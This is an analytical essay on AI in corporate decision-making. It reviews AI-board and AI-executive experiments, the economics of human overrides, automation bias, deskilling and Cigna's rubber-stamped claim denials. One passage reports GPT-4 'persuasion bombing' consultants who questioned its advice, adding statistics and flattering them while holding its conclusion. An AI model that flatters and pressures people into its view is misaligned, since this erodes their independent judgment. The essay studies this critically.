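In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that studies the right amount earns more than one that studies too little, so it isn't obvious why competition would punish oversight that is worth its cost. The argument that it does is strongest where the benefits of oversight are rare or go to someone outside the company. Suppose human review costs a company 1 percent of its value each year and removes a 2 percent yearly risk of losing 80 percent of that value. The review is worth having because it saves an average of 1.6 percent a year. But a competitor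 without it has an 82 percent chance of going ten years with no disaster. If that happens, the competitor will look better managed the whole time, and investors who judge by results may well reward it over the company that kept human review.

The importance of speed also varies. A company that sets thousands of prices a day can't have a person approve each one, whereas a board that takes an extra week over a £400 million purchase will seldom lose the deal. Competition should therefore put more pressure on operational decisions than on the typical reserved matter.

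In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of change will be set by people and organisations, which adapt more slowly. They consider existing institutions a source of stability, although they also want serious reform of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that the largest economic effects would take decades. They expected people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

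This reply concerns the speed of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe more than its direction. Slow change gives boards and legislators time to respond, but they still have to use it. New companies may also adapt faster than old ones, since they have no established procedures to replace. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a different weakness in them, their assumption of uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption matters less for boards than for predictions about the whole economy, because present systems can already summarise board papers and value acquisitions.

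Company law also limits the effects of competition, because every Delaware company must have human directors and so none can gain an advantage by abolishing them. But the law doesn't fix how many hours directors spend on a proposal, so a company can reduce that time without giving up any formal power. This can happen quickly, since a director can start relying on AI summaries before the company changes any of its procedures. Thompson Coburn's survey suggested that many American directors already use generative AI for board work.

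## An AI board tested against six human boards

Directors who spend less time on a proposal lose little if an AI system would have made a better decision. In a poll of 500 chief executives, cited in INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, 94 percent thought AI could advise them better than at least one member of their board. That is a low standard, since most boards have a weak member. The article, published by Harvard Business Review, describes a 2025 experiment that compared whole boards.

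### How the experiment worked

Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD, a business school in France, and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania led the research. Human executives made up six boards and AI agents made up a seventh. Each board worked on the same business case, with the same agenda, in a two-hour meeting that was transcribed.

The AI board was a multi-agent simulation in which separate software agents played the directors. The agents followed standard board procedure and held the discussion without human direction. They interacted through a structured memory, a stored record they could draw on when replying.

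Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged all the boards, and the human boards also assessed themselves. The Institute of Directors lists the eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decision was to implement, use of facts, depth of exploration, collective learning, directors' participation, fairness of the process and the chair's performance.

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost all the criteria. In its summary, INSEAD calls the lead significant on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusiveness and planning for implementation, but gives no scores. According to the assessors, the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the papers they had received. The AI board cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them during the meeting, and attached conditions and next steps to its decisions. Its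 weakness was the interpersonal side of governance, such as building trust.

### One case and one AI board

Only two of the eight criteria, decision quality and ease of implementation, concern the decision itself. The assessors judged both by reading what the boards produced. No company's later results could show whether they were right, so they could have mistaken a clear plan with next steps for a good one.

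Some of the other criteria favour software for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Agents can be programmed to share the time evenly, whereas a human chair has to interrupt a talkative colleague. Language models also produce complete, orderly sentences, which make a transcript of people talking look muddled by comparison. The experts found the human discussions difficult to follow, but the participants may not have. If a single model played every AI director, equal participation would have meant hearing much the same view several times.

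The human boards' neglect of their papers is harder to dismiss as an effect of the exercise. Justice Lee's description of directors skimming long packs in the Star case suggests that real boards share the weakness. Real directors might still do better than executives in an exercise, because they have more reason to read when they may have to defend a decision in court.

The experiment also had only one AI board, so it gives no idea of how a second would have done, though its six human boards give some idea of how much human boards vary. Researchers who had models run simulated companies found that the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on another.

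The article proposes using AI boards to simulate discussions, test options and find blind spots, but does not recommend replacing human boards. Shekshnia also suggests using AI as a coach that tells the chair when one director has talked for too long or when the others have ignored a good remark. Birchall reports that some executives already create digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. The pump company's directors could run an AI board on the £400 million purchase a week before their own meeting and read the transcript for objections they had missed. That would give them much of the benefit the experiment found without giving the AI a vote like SKAI's.

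### What the exercise left out

Every board in the experiment worked from the same case. In a real company, one director may have heard from a former colleague that a rival's largest customer is unhappy. An exercise that puts all the relevant facts in the board papers removes this advantage and rewards whoever reads them most thoroughly. Real executives also often work with poor data on problems that nobody has defined. Because of this difference, the BCG Henderson Institute began trying out AI in the management meetings of Giesswein, an Austrian shoe company, in October 2023.

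The exercise also had no management team that would have to work with the board afterwards. In Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026), the finance scholar Angie Low argues that managers take bold risks only if they trust the board to judge an honest failure fairly, and she doubts that they would trust an AI system to do so. Her argument is plausible, but relationships between boards and managers also have a drawback. In Ferreira and Li's model, a board that is reluctant to dismiss its chief executive keeps a weak one for longer.

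### GPT-4o in a simulated car industry

An earlier experiment did measure business results. In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people run companies in a simulation of the American car industry. The players were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. In each round they chose from more than 500,000 combinations of decisions and tried to raise their company's market value without giving a virtual board reason to dismiss them.

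Researchers compared the two best students and the two best managers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. GPT-4o beat them on almost every measure, yet the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students. After some early successes, GPT-4o had tried to maximize growth and profit, and it adapted badly when a simulated pandemic cut demand. The best students had grown more carefully and stayed flexible enough to change their strategy.

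The bank managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board dismissed both sooner than the students. So the experiment gives no reason to think that experienced managers would have caught GPT-4o's error. Newer models have also failed when conditions changed.

### Language models as finance chief and chief executive

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 language models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, a model could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do nothing. If cash fell below zero, the run ended with a score of zero.

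Fewer than one in five runs reached the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro survived half of its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 a fifth and GPT-5.4 none. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80 percent of its runs and scored $79 million on average. Two finance professionals survived every time and averaged $152 million. Most of the models' failures came between months 40 and 60, during an economic downturn. The professionals could absorb the downturn because they had built a large cash reserve in the first 20 months.

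This comparison may exaggerate the human lead. The two finance experts who played had the same lengths of experience, at least 8 and 14 years, as the two who had checked the simulator's accounts, so they may have been the same people. If so, they had an advantage over the models because they already knew the simulator.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models as chief executive of a simulated software company. The company started with $1 million and no customers, and each model ran it three times for up to 500 days. The models could see sales and complaints but had to infer how satisfied customers were and what competitors would do. The table shows the three models that made money in their best run and the three that never went bankrupt.

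| Model | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 |

The models that made money also bankrupted the company at least once, and the ones that survived every run lost most of the money they started with. A board that chose GPT-5.6 Sol based on its best run would not have known that the model's other two runs failed at around day 190.

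A simple program with fixed prices and no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. But Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, whereas the models had to learn about the market as they went. The benchmark has no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

The scoring also matters, because only the final cash counted. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both ran their customer numbers down to zero before the end of their best runs. This did not lower their scores, but it would have left a real board with a company that had no customers.

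In an easier simulation, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a start-up for a year. Three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they began with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with $1.27 million on average.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better, but newer models aren't always better strategists. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school exercise in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one. Some models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the average of 249 MBA students. The later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below the students, partly because they favoured the established business. They earned high profits over the eight rounds but lost points for weak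 sales of the new technology, so a company that cared only about profit in that period would have ranked them higher.

Excessive caution was also the most common failure in Dai, Peng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which tested five small or older models, including Gemma 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models had to move capital between a company's divisions, and 21 of their 65 plans were too cautious for the situation. In one scenario, a division's market had shrunk by 35 percent, but Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3 percent of the company's capital.

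A board that can approve or refuse proposals would struggle to catch errors like these. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 percent of its months as finance chief, so directors would have had no proposals to refuse in those months. A system that neglects a new technology may report excellent profits for years. In the software simulation, GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point and finished its best run with $33,000, so directors who judged it by its results would have trusted it most just before they needed to stop it. To catch such failures, directors would have to ask what the system had not proposed and how the company would cope if demand fell.

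### What an override costs

Directors have the opposite problem if an AI system's judgment is better than theirs. Suppose the pump company's system is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the directors, judging alone, are right in 75 percent. Suppose also that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the directors', and that each wrong decision costs the company £10 million.

In 100 decisions, the directors and the system disagree 30 times on average. The system is right in 22.5 of these cases and the directors in 7.5, so an override based on disagreement alone has a one in four chance of being right. Such an override saves £10 million if it is right and loses £10 million if it is wrong, for an average loss of £5 million. If the directors override the system whenever they disagree, they are right 75 percent of the time, the same as without the system, and the company gains nothing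 from it.

If the directors never override the AI, the company gets the full 90 percent, but it would have got that without asking them. This is a difficulty for the reserved-power model, which gives humans final authority on the assumption that they will sometimes use it well.

Whether an override pays depends on the particular decision more than on who is right more often overall. Let q be the chance that the override is right, G the gain from correcting an error, and L the loss from rejecting a good recommendation. The override pays on average if

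qG > (1 − q)L, or q > L/(G + L).

When G and L are equal, the directors need to be more than 50 percent sure. Merely disagreeing with a better judge doesn't make them that sure, but other things can.

### When an override pays

The directors may have evidence that the system lacked. Suppose they learn of a specific problem, such as the largest customer's plan to leave, in 60 percent of the cases where the system is wrong, and hear an equally alarming but false report in 2 percent of the cases where it is right. Over 100 decisions, they get 6 genuine warnings and about 2 false ones. If they override the system only when they have such a warning, 77 percent of their overrides are right. The company makes 94 good decisions instead of 90 and gains £42 million.

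The result depends heavily on the quality of the warnings. If false warnings occurred in 10 percent of the cases where the system was right, there would be 9 for every 6 genuine ones. Acting on them would cost the company £30 million, so directors who act on rumours would do better not to override the system.

Low describes a board in which one director opposes the chief executive's proposal and the AI system supports it. Low suspects that as AI improves, the other directors will trust the system more than their colleague, and this worries her. They would be right to trust the system in three cases out of four if the dissenter merely disagrees, but probably wrong if she has spoken to the customer. So before the vote, the chair should ask the dissenter what she knows that wasn't in the board papers.

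An override can also be worthwhile when the directors are probably wrong, if the error they might prevent is large enough. Suppose every good acquisition gains the company £40 million and every bad one loses it £200 million. Following a system that is right 90 percent of the time still makes money on average. But the directors need only a 17 percent chance of being right to justify a refusal, and in an ordinary disagreement they have a 25 percent chance. Each refusal is therefore worth £20 million on average, even though three out of four reject a good deal. This policy is hard to defend because shareholders can see the good deals that a rival went on to make but not the losses that the board avoided.

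Overrides are also more valuable in conditions the system handles badly. A system that is right 90 percent of the time overall could be right 95 percent of the time in normal conditions, which cover eight decisions in nine, and only half the time during market upheavals, which cover the rest. If the directors are still right 75 percent of the time during an upheaval, they will be right in three out of four disagreements with the system, compared with about one in seven in normal conditions. But they would have to recognise the upheaval while it was happening and keep their judgment steady, which the bank managers in the Cambridge simulation did not do.

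Finally, the system may be pursuing the wrong goal. A board that told GPT-5.6 Sol to maximise cash by day 500 would have good reason to stop it from losing every customer. The directors wouldn't need to forecast better than the system to do this, because they would be correcting their own instructions.

All of these calculations assume that the directors know how good the system is and formed their own view before seeing its advice. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, asked Birchall how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right. A board that makes two large decisions a year would take a long time to judge the system by results alone. The company could test it on smaller weekly decisions, although success with those may not show that it can assess a £400 million purchase.

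Even directors who use their power well may rarely override the system. Those who override it only in response to specific warnings do so in about 8 decisions out of 100. At two large decisions a year, they have a 44 percent chance of going five years without an override.

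## Executives who consulted ChatGPT before a forecast

Directors can correct an AI system only if they have a view of their own to compare with its advice. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested how consulting ChatGPT affects executives' own views in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. About 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, whose chips power many AI systems and whose shares had risen steeply.

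Each participant looked at a chart of a stock's recent prices and privately forecast its price a month later. The researchers then split the participants at random. Half discussed the stock with peers in small groups, without AI. The other half consulted ChatGPT and were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

Both halves had started with similar expectations. The ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people who had talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the peer groups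 became less likely to do so.

### Why the forecasts rose

The researchers offer five explanations, which they did not test separately. ChatGPT probably extended Nvidia's past rise into the future. Its answers were so detailed and confident that many executives trusted them over their own judgment. ChatGPT also lacks the wariness a person may feel when looking at a steep price chart. Executives who talked with peers heard different opinions and did not want to look naive in front of them. Having such a powerful tool may also have made people feel they knew everything.

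Independent research supports the first explanation. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models forecast that share price trends will continue, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse. According to Princeton's published notes on a talk by Green (2026), the models forecast an average return of about 2 percent a month, while the shares returned 1.12 percent.

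Overconfidence is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because executives are already overconfident without it. An earlier version of the same paper (2024) cites a survey in which finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return. The ranges contained it only 36 percent of the time. ChatGPT's ranges showed much less overconfidence, so an executive who asked it for a range might have become more cautious.

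Bana and Julka cite a survey by the software company SAP in which about 74 percent of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. In the Nvidia experiment, however, executives who consulted colleagues made better forecasts than those who consulted ChatGPT.

### One stock and no decision

The finding about accuracy is the weakest of the three because it depends on what Nvidia's shares did next. Suppose both halves had started with an average forecast of $130. The ChatGPT users would have moved to $135.11 and the peer groups to $127.80. The peer groups would have been much closer if the price a month later was $125, but the ChatGPT users would have been closer if it was $140. Recruiting more executives would not help, since all forecasts of the same stock made on the same day are judged against the same later price. The changes in optimism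 and confidence are more reliable because they don't depend on that price.

Half the executives consulted ChatGPT without talking to peers, while the other half talked to peers without using ChatGPT. There was no comparison group of executives who reconsidered their forecasts alone, without ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from having no colleague to talk to. The researchers sensibly recommend consulting AI first and then debating its answer as a team, but no group in the experiment did this.

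Their version of ChatGPT had no live market data, and much stronger models now exist. The executives were also only making a forecast, and didn't have to commit money or answer to anyone. A board deciding whether to spend £400 million has more reason to be careful. But the pump company's valuation depends on forecasts of this kind, and if the finance director consults an AI system alone before writing the board paper, the directors will receive any optimism it adds as part of the company's own estimate.

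### People and AI together, before ChatGPT

Automation bias is older than generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it from aviation, with automated systems that didn't use AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

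On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could have been due to chance.

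The result also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people with 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

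Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, but their involvement helped most where they needed the AI least, which is awkward for the reserved-power model. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so more business decisions may now resemble the hotel reviews. The findings are averages, however, and *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) notes that they can't establish how a particular executive team will perform.

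### Professionals who accept wrong advice

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Most evidence on both comes from people with no expertise in the task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices. The best evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers often know the right answer.

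*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed recommendations, they lowered those scores by about 28 points on average.

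An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists had shown an even larger effect. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying these figures to hospitals. The AI was simulated, nearly a third of its suggestions were wrong in the main test, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

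Professionals can also miss what an AI system fails to mention. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their typical detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. A director could similarly miss a customer's right to leave if an AI summary omits it.

Wrong advice did less damage in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue before and after seeing an AI estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those switches, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 29 did the reverse. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it made the errors they caused larger.

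Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion. Directors who test an AI system's advice by questioning the system may therefore become more convinced without having checked anything. They would learn more from customer contracts or a separate valuation.

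### Professionals who reject right advice

People can also make the opposite error and underuse a good system. In a 2024 trial, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases, half with GPT-4 and half without. Sánchez reports that the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, but the trial did not establish which.

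In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 percent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Random overrides would have rejected correct advice three quarters of the time, so the participants' judgment about when to override added little.

### Expertise, incentives and explanations

Expertise reduces automation bias, as the radiologists' results suggest, but doesn't eliminate it. But the 2025 *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found much weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. This suggests that people defer to AI partly because they have no reason to check it.

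Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this directly, using AI advice that was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, participants were right 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it, while their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Paying for accuracy made them consult the AI less, override it more and answer better, but they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. The payments were small, and a director with a reputation to protect has more at stake. But it may take years to find out that an acquisition was bad, whereas the participants' answers could be marked at once.

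Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, and in a trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), showing clinicians visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased advice. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) helps account for these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A director can quickly check a reference to a contract clause, but not a system's reasons for choosing a discount rate.

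Signaling which recommendations to check closely may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

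### When AI improved the human decision

AI helped doctors in the largest trials. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marked suspicious tissue raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 percent. Sánchez suspects that the doctors benefited because the AI in both trials pointed to something they could look at. A diagnosis written in fluent prose and a recommendation to buy a company are both harder to check.

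AI also improved diagnosis in a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium*. Doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. Doctors may defer to AI less in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference in their diagnoses or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

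Human review can also serve a goal the system neglects. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed AI recommendations ended up with a more gender-balanced set of candidates than the AI recommended on its own.

The most relevant example for boards is the trial at Giesswein, an Austrian shoe company with $85 million in revenue. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe bringing AI into its executive team's meetings over about a year. The company was making decisions that many others would reserve for the board. It closed its Austrian factories, outsourced all production and entered the American market. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the researchers gave ChatGPT the agenda and asked which questions the team should discuss. When outsourcing came up, they asked for arguments on both sides and showed the answers during the meeting.

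Bana and Julka report that the AI led the executives to consider alternatives they might otherwise have missed. Its main benefit was to interrupt habitual thinking and slow decisions enough for people to reflect. Nearly the opposite happened in the Nvidia experiment, which may be because people used ChatGPT differently. The Nvidia forecasters each consulted it alone and wanted a number, whereas Giesswein's executives saw its output together, and much of it was questions and counterarguments.

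The evidence from Giesswein is thin, however. It comes from one company with no comparison group, and the researchers judged the results by interviewing the two brothers who run it. The brothers may have had better discussions without making better decisions.

### What an acceptance rate hides

How often a board accepts an AI system's recommendations doesn't, by itself, show whether the board is using AI as Giesswein did or as the Nvidia forecasters did. A high acceptance rate may mean that the system is good, in which case relying on it can save effort with little downside, or that nobody is checking the recommendations. The table shows two imaginary boards that each receive 100 recommendations.

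| | Attentive board | Inattentive board |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Right advice accepted | 89 | 63 |
| Right advice rejected | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 1 | 27 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 7 | 3 |

Both boards' minutes would show 90 approvals and 10 refusals. But the attentive board has a good system and catches seven of the system's eight mistakes. The inattentive board has a much worse system and accepts 90 percent of its advice whether the advice is right or wrong, so it would do as well by refusing every tenth recommendation unread.

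The useful measure is the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It is 84 percentage points for the attentive board and zero for the other board. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants accepted 72 percent of the right advice and 61 percent of the wrong, a gap of 11 points. Changing the interface changed how often they accepted advice but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

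To calculate this gap, someone has to know which advice was wrong, which is difficult with board decisions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about hiring, where people may disagree about what a fair outcome would have been. An acquisition that fails may still have been a reasonable risk, and nobody learns how a rejected one would have turned out. Deliberately planting errors in the advice avoids this problem. If each board in the table reviewed ten recommendations with planted errors, the attentive board would catch about nine and the inattentive board about one.

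It also matters what people would have decided without the AI, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures in two ways. When people have recorded an answer before seeing the advice, the paper counts how often they switch after a disagreement. When they haven't, it compares their decisions with those of a group that had no AI. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first also makes them less likely to over-rely on the AI, so the first method may make people look more independent than they are in ordinary work.

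### Whether people lose the skill to check

Even a board that passes such a test might fail it later if its directors get out of practice. The direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy and is conflicting. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without it in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

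Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but had no significant gain or loss once it was gone.

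The Norwegian trial was better designed because its comparison was planned in advance, but it doesn't rule out a loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results while they were using it, so they may never have depended on it much.

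Directors could be more vulnerable to losing their skills than these doctors, who kept performing the procedure themselves while the software monitored it. A director who reads an AI system's valuation may stop valuing companies altogether. The loss would also be much harder to detect, because the Polish researchers needed 1,443 procedures to find a fall of six points, and no board makes nearly that many large decisions.

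## Human sign-off at volume: Cigna's claim denials and the laws on human review

A board makes only a few large decisions a year, so its directors could study each one. Companies also give employees the final say over thousands of small decisions, and software can prepare these much faster than people can read them. The American health insurer Cigna is the best-documented example.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

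In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, with The Capitol Forum, on how Cigna handled bills for certain routine tests. Many American states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors, though they don't sit on its board.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the code for each test with a list of diagnoses that Cigna thought justified it. Cigna paid the claim if the codes matched and otherwise sent it to a medical director to sign the refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

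Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

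### Whether the figures are plausible

According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. Three medical directors signed about 264,000 of the denials. The busiest signed 121,000, which would have taken about an hour each working day at the average speed.

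The former doctor's account implies 0.2 seconds per claim, one-sixth of the 1.2-second average. The two figures could both be right if some batches took longer than others. The average is also consistent with some careful review, since a doctor who spent a minute on one claim in 50 and no time on the rest would average 1.2 seconds. But the former employees did not describe anyone working that way.

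Cigna's figures are consistent with 300,000 denials in two months. The company reports that PxDx automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1 percent of all claims. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months, and Cigna received more than 30 million in all. Those totals are plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people.

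### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) objected that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. It added that most patients pay nothing extra, since doctors in its network should not bill them for a refused claim. A doctor can also resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna described the doctors' work as individual review, with no more than 50 claims sent at a time. At 1.2 seconds each, 50 claims take one minute, which might be enough time to notice an odd entry on a screen but not to read 50 files.

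In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation that contained the 1.2-second figure. It also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Software that compares codes by fixed rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right that it isn't AI.

Cigna has a better defence in cost. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing small claims cost more than paying them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, whereas an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had been paying for all of these tests without looking at the file. In this case, PxDx therefore replaced automatic payment, rather than careful human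 judgment, with automatic refusal for some diagnoses, and a doctor had to sign the refusals.

The officials who added the nerve test to the list made a real decision. They had estimates of the savings, and their presentation acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience". In practice, they had authority over thousands of claims a year, because the doctors who signed the letters seldom used their formal authority.

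Cigna's doctors could also have learned little about their mistakes from appeals, because the company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, which would be 15,000 appeals from 300,000 denials. ProPublica reports that about 80 percent of appeals succeeded in a different part of Cigna that approves treatment in advance for people on its Medicare plans. If the same share of PxDx appeals succeeded, Cigna would know that 12,000 denials were wrong and 3,000 were right. It wouldn't know how many of the other 285,000 were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 4 and 99 percent.

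### The lawsuit over who decided

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the argument in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans.

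Drozd thus refused to treat a nominal sign-off as a decision by the person who signed. But he was interpreting the wording of insurance plans, and at that stage of a case a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Nobody has yet proved in court what the doctors did.

Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims and they had no evidence that it had. A patient sees the refusal and the signature but not the process behind them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this lack of evidence as a wider difficulty in lawsuits against insurers.

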